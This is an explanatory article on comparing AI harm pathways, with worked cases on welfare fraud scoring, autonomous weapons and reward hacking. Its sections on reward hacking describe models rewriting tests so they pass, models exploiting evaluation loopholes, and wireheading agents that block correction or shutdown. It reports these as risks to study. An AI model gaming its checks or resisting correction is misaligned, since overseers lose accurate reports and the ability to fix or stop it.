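# Comparing the ways advanced AI could harm people

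## What comparing harm pathways involves

Artificial intelligence (AI) can harm people in ways that have little in common. A harm pathway is a chain of causes from a source of danger, through an event, to injury or loss. Comparing harm pathways means describing several of these chains in the same terms, estimating how bad and how probable each one is, and using the result to decide where preventive work would do the most good. Most of the vocabulary comes from older fields such as workplace safety, flood protection and nuclear engineering.

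Three cases serve as worked examples. In government scoring, a public body uses automated ratings of people to decide whom to investigate, pay, restrict or punish. For example, a benefits agency might stop a family's payments because a computer model gave their claim a high fraud score. The second case is autonomous weapons, which, once activated, select and attack targets without further human intervention. On 6 July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians at a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, and Ukrainian specialists believe that a small onboard computer chose the final target, according to Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of reporting by The New York Times. The third case is reward hacking, in which a system scores highly on a measurable stand-in for a goal in a way that fails the goal itself. For example, a coding system that should repair a program might rewrite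 the program's tests so that they pass. In the extreme form, called wireheading, the system takes control of its own score or of the process that produces it.

### The vocabulary of risk

A house beside a river illustrates the basic terms. The river is a hazard, something that could cause harm, though on most days it doesn't. The event is the change that starts the harm, in this case the river overflowing and flooding the house. The consequence is the resulting harm to the household, from ruined floors to, at worst, a drowning.

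*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) applies the same sequence to AI. In one example, the hazard is an AI model with capabilities useful for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, the event is the release of an agent of one of these types, and the consequence is mass injury and death. Chin admits that choosing which of several contributing conditions to call the hazard takes some judgement, and picks the model's capability because it can also serve medical research. The worked cases also fit the sequence, though the choice of entry in the first column is similarly open to argument.

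| Case | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| House by a river | The river | Water enters the house | Damage, injury, drowning |
| Government scoring | An agency's practice of acting on automated ratings | A wrong rating leads officials to stop a payment | Lost income, debt, distress |
| Autonomous weapon | A weapon able to choose its own targets | The weapon attacks civilians | Injury and death |
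| Reward hacking | A trained tendency to raise the score without doing the task | Faulty work goes into use | Loss or injury to people who relied on the work |

People often use "hazard" and "risk" interchangeably in everyday speech. *Hazard and Risk*, from Ireland's workplace safety regulator, the HSA, distinguishes them using the example of water spilled on a floor. A barrier that keeps people away leaves the hazard in place but makes the risk very small. Even specialists use "risk" in several senses. *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists five common technical ones, including an unwanted event, its cause, its probability and its statistical expectation. Two people who disagree about which of two dangers is "the bigger risk" may be using the word in different senses, so it is safer to use narrower terms for quantities.

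Severity is how bad the harm is if it happens, counting its kind, the number of people affected, its duration and whether anyone can undo it. Likelihood is the probability that the harm happens within a stated period and under stated conditions. Expected harm combines the two. For each possible outcome, multiply its probability by its severity, then add up the results:

expected harm = (p₁ × s₁) + (p₂ × s₂) + …

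First Street's *Flood Factor probabilities* describes a home with a 50% chance each year of some flooding, perhaps only in the yard, and a 10% chance of a more extreme flood. The 50% includes the 10%, so the chance of only a shallow flood is 40%. If a shallow flood did $500 of damage and an extreme one $40,000 (both figures are invented), the expected harm would be 0.4 × $500 + 0.1 × $40,000, or $4,200 a year, and $4,000 of that would come from the rarer flood.

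According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this way of measuring danger entered risk analysis with the *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, an American study of nuclear power. If severity is measured in deaths, expected harm is the average number of deaths, weighted by probability. Measuring severity differently changes the measure of risk and may change the ranking. Expected harm also doesn't show how the harm is spread. One certain death and a one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths both equal one expected death, but many people would not treat them alike.

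### What a likelihood has to state

A percentage attached to a harm can't be interpreted without three other facts, one of which is the period it covers. USGS's *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* explains that a "100-year flood" is one so large that a flood of that size or bigger has a 1 in 100 chance of happening in any given year. If each year is independent of the last, the chance of avoiding such a flood for thirty years is 0.99 multiplied by itself thirty times, or about 0.74. The same risk is therefore 1% for a single year and 26% over a thirty-year mortgage. FloodSmart Canada's *1-in-100 Year Flood* gives homeowners the 26% figure.

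The threshold for what counts matters as much. The home in First Street's example has a 50% chance of flooding each year if any water counts, but a 10% chance if only the more extreme flood counts. A surveyor who quotes one figure to a buyer thinking of the other misleads the buyer, even though the figure is correct.

The likelihood of a harm also depends on whether the estimate counts what people do to prevent it. Agrimetrics' *Rivers and Sea defended and undefended flood risk extents* describes two sets of flood maps for England. One shows the land that would flood if there were no defences, and the other takes the defences into account. Neither gives the "real" likelihood, because the right map depends on the decision. The undefended map is the one to use when deciding whether a flood wall is worth building, and the defended map suits a family deciding whether to move in behind it. The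 defended map still doesn't guarantee that the family's home will stay dry, since defences can fail or water can come over the top, as Natural Resources Wales' *Areas benefitting from flood defences* warns.

Estimates about AI need the same three labels. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of AI risk. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The estimates covered late 2025 to late 2030. The highest severity level, "catastrophic", included outcomes such as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial loss. The experts gave separate answers for a "business-as-usual" future, in which organisations and governments keep their existing practices and add no measures aimed at AI, and a "pragmatic mitigations"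 future, with cost-effective efforts to address the risks.

Saeri and colleagues deliberately kept their description of the second future short, and they acknowledge that different experts may have pictured different sets of policies. Readers also have to choose which future's results to use. *Unmitigated?* (2026), a study of how the world's largest companies respond to AI risks, uses the business-as-usual answers because that future fits the lack of acknowledgement of AI risks it found among those companies. A reader who expected regulators to step in soon would have reason to prefer the other set.

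Thresholds vary even more. Chin's example of a catastrophic risk is several million fatalities or severe disruption to the global order, while Saeri and colleagues point to an earlier forecasting study that used a threshold of 800 million deaths. A low probability from that study and a higher one from the Delphi panel could both be right. "Catastrophic harm" means harm above a very high threshold, but there is no agreed threshold, so writers need to state theirs whenever they use the term.

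### Training, reward and agents

All three worked cases can involve machine learning, in which a program's behaviour comes from examples instead of rules written by a programmer, though some government scoring systems do use hand-written rules. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual method. A neural network is a large set of simple calculating units arranged in layers, and each connection between units has a strength, or weight. During training, the network produces an output for an example, and an algorithm measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it. Developers repeat this very many times. For a fraud-scoring model, the examples might be old benefit claims, each marked with whether investigators found fraud. For the Zaporizhzhia drone, Meduza reports, earlier training is thought to have enabled the system to recognise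 things such as propane tanks.

The models behind chatbots are trained on billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, which gives them broad knowledge but no particular job. Developers then refine them, using techniques that include reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, the model produces an output and receives a score, which serves as the reward signal. The score may be based on human raters' judgements or on an automatic check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct or whether code runs properly. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's weights so that high-scoring kinds of output become more frequent.

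The word "reward" can mislead, because the reward signal is a number in a calculation, and the system doesn't need to enjoy it or know that it exists. The number matters for harm because it is a measurable proxy for what the developers want. For example, developers who want working software might measure how many tests it passes. When code passes the tests without working properly, training still strengthens whatever raised the score, and the resulting habit can stay in the model's weights when people later use it for real work.

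An AI agent, in the current commercial sense, is a model that developers have connected to tools such as a web browser, a memory and a computer interface so it can pursue a goal over many steps. A user states the goal in ordinary language. The system then makes a plan, takes an action, reads the result and continues, with much less human supervision than a chatbot that answers one question at a time. Bengio and colleagues note that this makes it harder for people to step in before a failure does damage. In reinforcement learning theory, "agent" has a broader sense and covers anything that selects actions and receives a reward, including a small program that plays a video game. The definition of wireheading relies on this broader sense.

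### Who has to compare, and what they decide

Regulators and ministers decide which practices to forbid, which to permit under conditions and which to leave alone for now. If they act early, they may entrench a useless or harmful rule, but if they wait for conclusive data, they leave people exposed to harm. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma".

Governments already compare very different dangers. Britain's National Risk Register covers 95 of them, from pandemics to failures of the water supply, and the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) explains the method. Officials take a reasonable worst case for each danger and score both its likelihood and its impact on areas such as human welfare, the economy and the environment from 1 to 5. The likelihood covers five years for accidents and natural hazards but only two for malicious acts, because malicious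 threats change faster. A flood and a cyber attack with the same likelihood score therefore do not have the same chance of happening in a given year. The government classes the evolving impact of AI as a chronic risk, one that gradually weakens security or the economy over many years. It assesses chronic risks by a separate method, so AI has no place of its own on the register's grid of likelihood and impact, but officials must still show how it worsens the sudden emergencies in the register.

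AI laboratories face narrower but more frequent decisions about which dangerous capabilities to test for, which safeguards to add, and whether to release a model. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated documents on how they plan to manage such risks. Laboratories have their own interests at stake in these decisions. Saeri and colleagues point out that a developer that slows down for safety bears the competitive disadvantage itself, while most of the benefit goes to everyone else.

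One familiar rule, which Saeri and colleagues cite from the risk-management standard ISO 31000, is to spread effort in proportion to expected harm. This suits an organisation responsible for a whole list of dangers, but it suits a single foundation choosing its next grant less well, since a very large danger may already be well funded or may offer nothing useful to fund.

Researchers choosing a field commit years of work rather than money. They can hardly work on ten problems at once, retraining is slow, and their own skills may matter more to the choice than a modest difference in the size of two dangers.

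### The steps of a comparison

Whoever is deciding, the work falls into seven steps, and a comparison can go wrong at any of them.

1. Divide AI harm into pathways distinct enough to compare. Overlaps lead to double counting: by the account of Saeri and colleagues, an AI system that helps somebody make a biological weapon plausibly belongs under two of their 24 headings.
2. Trace each pathway from hazard to consequence, link by link. An analyst who leaves out a difficult link will make the harm look easier to bring about than it is.
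3. Compare the structures of the pathways: whether somebody intends the harm, where a person could interrupt it, and whether there is a common cause, meaning one condition that makes several pathways more likely at once.
4. Measure severity on a common scale. The scale has to find room for deaths, lost income and lost rights, and any rate of exchange between them is open to dispute.
5. Estimate likelihood, with the period, the threshold and the assumption about prevention written beside the number.
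6. Choose what to work on. Besides expected harm, this takes in tractability (how much of a risk an additional unit of work would remove) and neglectedness (how little work a risk already receives relative to its size).
7. Check existing priorities against the evidence, and go back to an earlier step if they do not fit.

Mistakes also multiply. If an analyst overstates both the severity and the likelihood of a harm tenfold, the expected harm comes out a hundred times too large, and careful work at step six will not correct it.

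The three cases differ greatly in how much evidence is available for these steps. Government scoring tends to leave records, because agencies send letters, families appeal and auditors can ask for the files. Evidence about autonomous weapons comes largely from battlefields and from the parties to the fighting. *Fully autonomous Russian drone kills three Ukrainians* (Ruberry, 2026), citing The New York Times, reports that experts believe the Zaporizhzhia deaths were the first that Russia had inflicted without a human in the loop. But that account leans heavily on Ukrainian officials and investigators, and the wreckage they showed to reporters came from two other drones, according to Meduza. Developers can observe reward hacking directly in tests, and Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to exploit loopholes in evaluations. How often reward hacking will injure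 people, and how badly, depends partly on systems and uses that do not exist yet, so estimates rely more on laboratory studies, modelling and theory.

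## Dividing AI harm into comparable pathways

The way an analyst divides AI harms into categories can change how they rank. Suppose AI-assisted fraud causes 300 units of expected harm a year and bad medical advice from AI causes 200. Fraud ranks first. If the analyst splits fraud into phone, email and video-call fraud, at 100 units each, medical advice ranks first, even though the total harm from fraud is the same.

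Researchers have published dozens of lists of the ways AI could cause harm, for different purposes. Government scoring of citizens, autonomous weapons and reward hacking don't fit neatly into any of the best-known lists.

### Sorting by cause and by subject

The AI Risk Repository, a database at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), combines many of these lists. In *The AI risk repository*, Slattery, Saeri and colleagues (2026) drew 1,725 risks from 74 existing frameworks. They found that writers used the same word for different problems and different words for the same problem.

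*The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2024), an earlier account of the project, explains why the team built two classification schemes instead of one. Some frameworks dealt with how, when or why a danger arises, under headings such as "Humans create dangerous AI by mistake". Others named particular hazards, such as noisy training data. The team could not fit either kind under the other's headings.

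The causal scheme classifies each risk by whether a person or an AI system caused it, whether the outcome was an expected result of pursuing a goal, and whether the risk arose before or after the system went into use. Each classification has an "other" option for descriptions that are ambiguous or cover both possibilities. The domain scheme sorts the same risks by subject into seven domains, such as misinformation, and 24 subdomains, such as fraud and scams.

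The domain scheme works well as a checklist. An auditor can check which of the 24 subdomains a company's safety plan leaves out, and researchers can ask experts to rate each subdomain. The causal scheme helps more with prevention. A chatbot may produce abusive text because its developers trained it on abusive text or because a user tried to make it do so, and choosing better training data would mainly address the first cause.

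When the database held 1,612 risks, the team attributed 39% to people, 41% to AI systems and 20% to "other". It classified 34% as intentional, 35% as unintentional and 31% as "other". These are shares of the descriptions in the literature, so they don't measure how often each kind of harm happens. The team took each description as written and did not guess at intent, which partly explains why "other" is so large.

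### Sorting by mechanism and remedy

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* has only three categories. In misuse, someone deliberately uses AI to cause harm. In a malfunction, a system fails or behaves in unexpected and harmful ways. Systemic risks, such as disruption to jobs and damage to people's ability to make their own choices, come from the widespread use of AI across society and the economy. Bengio and colleagues intend the categories to help analyse how harms arise, and note that some risks fit more than one category and others fit none. They also note that the European Union's AI Act uses "systemic risk" differently, for large-scale harm from general-purpose models. An AI-assisted biological attack could be a systemic risk under the Act and misuse in the report.

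Google DeepMind, an AI laboratory, groups dangers by what would prevent them. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, describe four areas:

- **Misuse.** A user instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's intent, as when a hacker uses it to attack a power station. The main remedy is to keep such people away from dangerous capabilities.
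- **Misalignment.** The system knowingly causes harm that its developer did not intend, for example by giving a convincing answer that it "knows" to be wrong. Developers can supervise training better, and can also limit and monitor the system as they would an employee they didn't trust.
- **Mistakes.** The system causes harm without knowing that it will. An AI agent running a power grid might overload a line because it had no information that the line needed maintenance. Ordinary safety engineering, such as testing and gradual introduction, does much of the work here.
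- **Structural risks.** The harm comes from the interaction of many people, organisations or systems. Remedies often need new norms or institutions, which a developer can't supply alone.

This scheme uses "know" very broadly. A system counts as knowing if somebody could in principle find the reason for its harmful output in the system or its training. A loan model that marks down applicants from a minority group is therefore misaligned, even though it has no plan to hurt anyone. A chatbot that jokes about death to a user it doesn't know is at a funeral has made a mistake. Bengio and colleagues could call both malfunctions, but the remedies differ because the loan model needs correcting, while the chatbot lacked a fact about its surroundings.

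### What accident and misuse leave out

An older division had only two categories, accident and misuse. Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, objected that both tend to focus attention only on the last step before the harm, meaning the person who misused the technology or the system that behaved unexpectedly. This leads people to think of remedies for that step, such as punishing the culprit or hiring more careful engineers. The chain of causes is often much longer and offers more places to intervene.

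Their historical example is Europe's railways before the First World War. According to a prominent but disputed account, interlocking timetables forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped cause and widen the war. Nobody misused the trains, and they ran as intended. AI might affect nuclear deterrence in a similar way. A state that fears AI will help a rival find its submarines has more reason to strike early in a crisis, even if no AI system takes part in the war that follows.

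Structural risk is the usual term for harm that arises from incentives and interactions among many actors, without any of them intending it or any one system failing. Shah and colleagues classify a harm as structural if neither changing one person's behaviour nor fixing one system would have prevented it.

The test is harder to apply than it looks. Zwetsloot and Dafoe also discuss the fatal crash of an Uber self-driving car in 2018. Early commentators blamed the car's vision system, but investigators found that the car had detected the victim early enough for its emergency brake to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched that brake off because they feared an oversensitive brake would make the car look bad beside its competitors. They also felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly considering closing the unit. These pressures were structural, but the crash fails the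 test because one engineer could have prevented the death by switching the brake back on.

According to *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, the structural category overlaps with accident and misuse, and defining it by how important structural causes are would leave its boundaries vague. Negligence is also hard to classify. In the discussion under *Why I hate the accident vs misuse AI x-risk dichotomy* ("x-risk" means a risk to humanity's survival or long-term future), one reader places it between accident and misuse. Rohin Shah, lead author of the DeepMind paper, comments there that people do blame Boeing for the 737 MAX "accidents", whereas "structural" suggests that no particular person or organisation was in the wrong. On that reading, calling the Uber crash structural would understate the fault of the people who disabled the brake.

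It is therefore more useful to consider structural causes in every pathway than to make them a separate category for a few. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025) takes a similar approach. It keeps a category for systemic risks, but treats competitive races and corporate indifference as "amplifiers" that make risks in every category more likely and more severe. Only a harm with no culprit and no fault, such as a war that neither side wanted, needs its own structural category.

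### Classifying the three cases

The table applies each scheme to the worked cases. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?* is the current online version of the MIT schemes. It lists lethal autonomous weapons under weapons and mass harm, and gives reward hacking as one cause of "AI pursuing its own goals". Most of the other entries come from applying the published definitions, and some could be disputed.

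| Scheme | Government scoring | Autonomous weapons | Reward hacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slattery and colleagues, by cause | Person or AI; intended or not | Person or AI; intended or not | AI; intent unclear; starts before release |
| Slattery and colleagues, by domain | Discrimination, surveillance or loss of autonomy | Weapons and mass harm | AI pursuing its own goals |
| Bengio and colleagues | Mostly out of scope | Mostly out of scope | Malfunction |
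| Shah and colleagues | Misalignment, mistake or structural | Misuse, mistake or structural | Misalignment |
| Zwetsloot and Dafoe | Accident or misuse, with structural causes | Accident or misuse, with structural causes | Accident, with structural causes |

MIT's taxonomy has no separate subdomain for government scoring. If a benefits agency's fraud model wrongly flags immigrant families more often than others, the case fits both unfair discrimination and the subdomain for people handing key decisions to AI. The report by Bengio and colleagues covers only general-purpose AI, and a fraud model usually does one job. The 2026 edition also dropped bias and privacy, which the 2025 edition covered, to concentrate on dangers at the frontier of AI capabilities. The report's omission of government scoring is therefore not evidence that anyone judged it a small risk.

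Whether autonomous weapons count as "misuse" depends on how the word is defined. Grey and Segerie classify them as misuse because their definition requires only that a person deploys AI intending harm. Shah and colleagues also require the user to act against the developer's intent. If a manufacturer designs a drone to attack civilians and an army uses it for that, the army hasn't misused it by this second definition, and it isn't clear where else in their scheme the deaths belong.

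Reward hacking could be classified as either intentional or unintentional, because it is unclear whose intention counts. If a coding system rewrites the tests to get a high score, the outcome is unintentional for its developers, who did not want it to change the tests. But MIT defines "intentional" as an expected outcome of pursuing a goal, and a high score is what the training rewarded.

Much of this trouble comes from the names of the cases. An autonomous weapon is a technology, reward hacking is a fault in training, and government scoring is a practice. A list of road dangers made up of lorries, worn brakes and commuting would have the same problem. A crash in a lorry with worn brakes on the way to work would belong under all three headings, and it would make little sense to ask whether worn brakes are more dangerous than lorries. The AI cases can overlap too. A weapon trained with rewards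 for hits in a simulator might learn to exploit a flaw in the simulator and later attack the wrong things.

Reward hacking harms people when they rely on the faulty work it produces. A model that finds a loophole in a laboratory test may waste some of the researchers' time, but it injures nobody. Comparing the number of loopholes found in tests with the number of people killed by drones therefore wouldn't show which danger is worse.

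### Rewriting the cases as pathways

To make AI harms comparable, an analyst can describe each case as a hazard, an event and a consequence. The easiest way is to start with the people who get hurt and work backwards, asking at each step what had to happen first. If that question has several answers, the harm's name covers several pathways, and the analyst should separate them.

For autonomous weapons, one possible consequence is dead civilians, and one possible event leading to it is that the weapon misidentifies them as soldiers. The hazard is then a weapon whose recognition system makes such errors, and neither the commander nor the manufacturer wants the result. Better testing and a rule against using the weapon near towns would both help. Shah and colleagues think severe harm from AI mistakes is generally unlikely, but they name military uses as one of two settings where it is most plausible,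 because competition may push armies to use AI despite the dangers.

The event may instead be a deliberate attack on civilians. Zwetsloot and Dafoe mention fears that advances in drones, navigation and target recognition will produce a new kind of mobile bomb. The hazard here is that people willing to attack civilians can obtain such a weapon. Better target recognition would make this pathway worse, because the weapon would find its victims more reliably. Controls on sales and the threat of prosecution are more promising safeguards.

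Civilians may also die in a war that neither side wanted. Zwetsloot and Dafoe quote Bob Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who thought the US would adopt autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did so and gained an advantage from "operating at machine speed". If both sides reason this way, each may come to depend on weapons that react faster than its commanders can. A minor clash could then grow before anyone stopped it, even if every weapon worked as designed. One side could slow its own weapons, but it would fear losing the next battle, so the remedy has to bind both sides.

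The pathways could be divided further, for example by listing separately the case where someone hacks an army's drones and turns them on a city. For most purposes this case belongs with deliberate attacks, because prevention in both cases aims to keep control of the weapon out of the wrong hands, though a security engineer might want a separate entry. Dividing by country or drone model is useful only if the remedy differs.

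The pathway behind a real event may be unclear. The deaths caused by the Zaporizhzhia drone belong with deliberate attacks on civilians if its operators sent it to hit petrol stations, but with recognition errors if they meant it to hit a military fuel store.

The same procedure divides government scoring into harm from mistakes and harm from deliberate repression. More accurate ratings would help a family wrongly suspected of fraud, but they would also help a government find and punish its critics. With reward hacking, people may rely on faulty work or, in the extreme case of wireheading, an agent may resist correction to keep control of its reward.

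| Pathway | Hazard | Event | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scoring: wrong rating | An agency acts on ratings that contain errors | Officials stop an innocent family's payments | Lost income, debt, distress |
| Scoring: control | A government can rate people's loyalty or behaviour | Officials restrict or punish people with low ratings | Lost freedom, fear of speaking out |
| Weapon: recognition error | A weapon confuses civilians with soldiers | It attacks people its operators meant to spare | Injury and death |
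| Weapon: deliberate attack | People willing to attack civilians can obtain the weapon | They send it against civilians | Injury and death |
| Weapon: escalation | Rival forces depend on weapons that outpace commanders | A minor clash grows before anyone stops it | Casualties of a wider war |
| Reward hacking: faulty work | A system has learned to raise its score without doing the task | People put its work into use, and the work fails | Loss or injury to those who relied on it |
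| Reward hacking: wireheading | A capable agent controls its own reward and acts to keep it | It blocks attempts to correct it or switch it off | Harm that people can no longer stop, possibly catastrophic |

The table omits one well-known worry about reward hacking. Bengio and colleagues warn that a model that finds loopholes in its evaluations could be released to the public with dangerous capabilities that nobody has noticed. A misleading test result harms people indirectly, by making other pathways more likely. It therefore belongs in those pathways as a step, because a separate entry would count the same injuries twice.

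### Testing the list

Slattery and colleagues found that existing classifications of AI risk generally fall short of best practice, with overlapping categories, gaps and arbitrary criteria. Four tests detect most of the faults that would make a comparison unreliable.

The entries should be the same kind of thing and roughly equal in breadth. Unequal breadth harms a ranking, as the fraud example shows, and mixing kinds harms it just as much. MIT's 24 subdomains include "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" alongside fraud and discrimination. This is reasonable in a catalogue but causes problems in a ranking, because competition between developers does its damage largely through the other subdomains. When rating competition, one expert might include all of that damage and another none of it, so their scores could be very different even if they agree about the facts.

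There should also be little double counting. AI-generated disinformation fits both MIT's misinformation domain and its domain for malicious actors, but MIT files such a risk under only the most relevant one. Counting it under both would overstate the total harm and push both domains up the ranking. Some overlap will remain in any list, but a fixed rule for borderline cases keeps it from distorting the figures. In the table above, a wrong rating that also discriminates counts once, as a wrong rating.

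The list of pathways must be complete enough for the decision it informs. The frameworks that Slattery and colleagues examined in the earlier version of their study mentioned an average of 8 of the 24 subdomains, and the broadest mentioned 19. A danger missing from a list tends to receive no money or attention, even though nobody has judged it to be small. The seven pathways above leave out many harms, including AI-assisted fraud and biological weapons. They are enough to compare the three worked cases, but not to determine which AI risk is the greatest.

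Finally, different entries should need different remedies. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) discuss the dangers of artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean future AI agents that are intelligent in a general way, as people are. Alignment work aims to make such a system pursue the goals people give it, but an obedient system is also more useful to a person with murderous goals. They argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, though some approaches could in principle avoid this. A foundation with a single entry for "dangerous AGI" might therefore pay for alignment research and record the whole danger as reduced, when part of it had grown. If two entries would lead everyone concerned to take the same precautions, however, the analyst can merge them.

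## How automated scoring by governments harms people

Government scoring can harm people when it rates them wrongly or when the government uses it to control them. Courts, auditors and parliamentary inquiries have documented wrong ratings in detail, mostly in the welfare systems of rich democracies. The evidence on control comes mainly from China, where outsiders have to rely on leaked files, purchase records and the software itself.

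A welfare score usually harms people through a five-step process. An agency collects records about people, a program turns the records into a score, a threshold separates suspicious scores from the rest, an official or a machine acts on the result, and the person affected can appeal. Every system makes some errors in the first three steps. The last two largely determine whether someone affected by an error spends an hour on the phone or loses their home.

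### Records and scores

The Dutch government's SyRI, short for "system risk indication", linked files from municipalities, the tax office, benefit agencies and other bodies to look for fraud. According to The Hague District Court's *SyRI legislation in breach of European Convention on Human Rights* (2020), the law allowed 17 categories of data, and the judges found it hard to think of any personal information that fell outside them. Each warning sign in a person's records earned points, with more points for rarer signs, and a person could be reported only if their total was above a fixed cut-off. One official example of a warning sign was renting several lock-up garages in one neighbourhood and registering several vehicles within a short time. Someone who did this might be running an undeclared business or might simply have an interest in old cars.

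Accurate records can produce a misleading score. In Denmark, an algorithm named "Really Single" is meant to predict whether people who claim extra payments for living alone really live alone. GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, reports that one of the algorithm's inputs is "unusual" or "atypical" living patterns, which plenty of honest people have.

Australia's Robodebt scheme made a simpler mistake. It used income averaging, which spreads a person's yearly earnings evenly across the year, to compare the income people had reported with tax office data (The New Daily, 2023). Suppose a student earns A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claims benefits in the second half and truthfully reports no income. Averaged over the year's 26 fortnights, the student appears to have hidden A$1,000 in every fortnight on benefits. The student's reports and the tax records are both correct,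 and the supposed debt comes entirely from the averaging.

A system that learns from past cases can also learn a correlation that officials have no right to use. From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a self-learning model with dozens of indicators to estimate whether a claim for childcare benefit contained errors. One indicator was whether the applicant was a Dutch national. Officials had added it because of what earlier checks had found, according to *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), the decision in which the Dutch data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, fined the finance ministry €2.75 million for this and two other uses of nationality data. Non-Dutch applicants who also matched other indicators were more likely to be checked. The regulator held that this was discriminatory, and the minister accepted its findings.

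### Why most flagged people can be innocent

Even a very good model can be wrong about most of the people it flags. If 1% of 10,000 claimants commit fraud, a model that catches 95% of the fraudsters and wrongly flags 2% of everyone else will flag 95 fraudsters and 198 innocent people.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committed fraud | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Did not | 198 | 9,702 | 9,900 |
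| Total | 293 | 9,707 | 10,000 |

Of the 293 flagged people, 198 are innocent, or about two in three. The model still classifies 9,797 of the 10,000 claimants correctly, so its seller could truthfully advertise 98% accuracy. Honest claimants outnumber fraudsters 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small percentage of them affects many people.

The share of flags that are wrong depends heavily on the base rate, which is the share of fraudsters in the population. If 10% of claimants committed fraud, the same model would flag 950 fraudsters and 180 innocent people, so fewer than one flag in six would be wrong. An agency that tests a model on suspicious old cases will therefore overestimate how well it will perform on ordinary applicants.

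Raising the threshold reduces wrong flags but lets more fraud through. If a stricter cut-off caught only 70 of the 100 fraudsters but cut the wrong flags to 50, most flags would be right and 30 fraudsters would go undetected. The choice of threshold depends on how much a missed fraud costs and what happens to an innocent person after a flag, so no threshold is correct on technical grounds alone.

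### From a flag to a penalty

In October 2013, Michigan's unemployment agency introduced MiDAS, an automated system that both found and decided fraud cases. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* reports that the state later admitted that the system had added large fines automatically and that no human had double-checked its conclusions. Such a check might have caught the errors. MiDAS also searched six years of old claims, so people could face accusations about payments from as far back as 2007.

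MiDAS's well-known 93% error rate applies to fraud findings that no human had reviewed, according to InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless*. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) explains that the state auditor's figure of 92% comes from appeals, only 8% of which upheld the fraud finding. Innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so that figure may overstate the error rate among everyone accused. By the time of the InsuranceNewsNet report, the state had confirmed that more than 20,000 of about 50,000 fraud findings from those two years, or at least four in ten, were false, and it expected the number to rise.

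Human review doesn't help much if the rules punish small mistakes severely. Dutch officials reviewed flagged childcare claims by hand. But Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) describes how the tax authority suspended payments to the parents it selected and demanded large sums back at once over a missing signature or a late contribution to childcare costs. The authority also had to show that its fraud detection paid for itself, which gave it a reason to seize money whether or not an accusation was right. Some families could no longer pay the rent or mortgage and lost their homes, and others broke up under the strain.

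The Dutch House of Representatives' *Blind voor mens en recht* (2024), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, traces this harsh treatment of claimants to the law. Legislation had removed the distinction between fraud and honest mistakes while making claimants responsible for the accuracy of complicated information. Even a model that perfectly identified applications with errors would have subjected many honest parents to these rules.

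### Appeals that fail or come late

To appeal, a person has to know about the decision and the reason for it. Open Minds reports that the Michigan agency failed to give proper notice to people accused through MiDAS in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Dutch parents knew they were under suspicion, but when they asked which evidence was missing, the authority often refused to explain. Under SyRI, the government could keep a risk report for two years without telling the person named in it, and The Hague District Court found it difficult to see how anyone could mount a defence.

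The appeal body also has to be willing to use its power. The Dutch inquiry concluded that the administrative courts knew about the policy's devastating effects and ignored them. In Australia, Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that numerous tribunal decisions rejected income averaging, yet the scheme continued. A successful appeal cancelled one person's debt but didn't change how debts were calculated for everyone else. According to the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, heavy public criticism had begun by the end of 2016, but the government kept raising debts from averaged income alone until November 2019. The Commission's witnesses included mothers whose children had died by suicide after receiving debt notices.

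Compensation is slower still and rarely reaches everyone. Michigan's victims waited nearly nine years for a settlement, according to a University of Michigan explainer (2024). About 40,000 people faced accusations, according to the AI Incident Database, but lawyers identified only about 8,100 who qualified. This was partly because the settlement covered only people whose wages or other assets the state had seized on or after 9 March 2015. Split evenly, the $20 million settlement would give each of them about $2,470 before lawyers' fees.

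### How many people, and how much of it was AI

The size of these scandals depends on what one counts. In Robodebt, the Australian government demanded A$1.73 billion in unlawful debts from more than 400,000 people, according to the trade publication Mortgage Business, and wrongly collected more than A$750 million from 381,000 people, according to The New Daily. The *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* puts the number of victims higher, at more than 500,000. A 2020 settlement was worth A$1.2 billion, mostly in refunds and cancelled debts. In September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million in compensation.

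The Dutch count has recently become less certain. The government compensated 44,000 people, but at least 20,000 of them were not really victims, according to an investigation by the newspaper NRC described in NL Times' *Some 20,000 parents wrongly compensated as victims of benefits scandal, sources say* (2026). Each had received €30,000 or more. NRC relied on seven insiders and internal emails and memos, so the figure could change. If it holds, at most 24,000 of the compensated parents were real victims, which is still several times what the government first expected. Compensation records are a poor measure of harm because they can include people who lost nothing and, as in Michigan, leave out many who were harmed.

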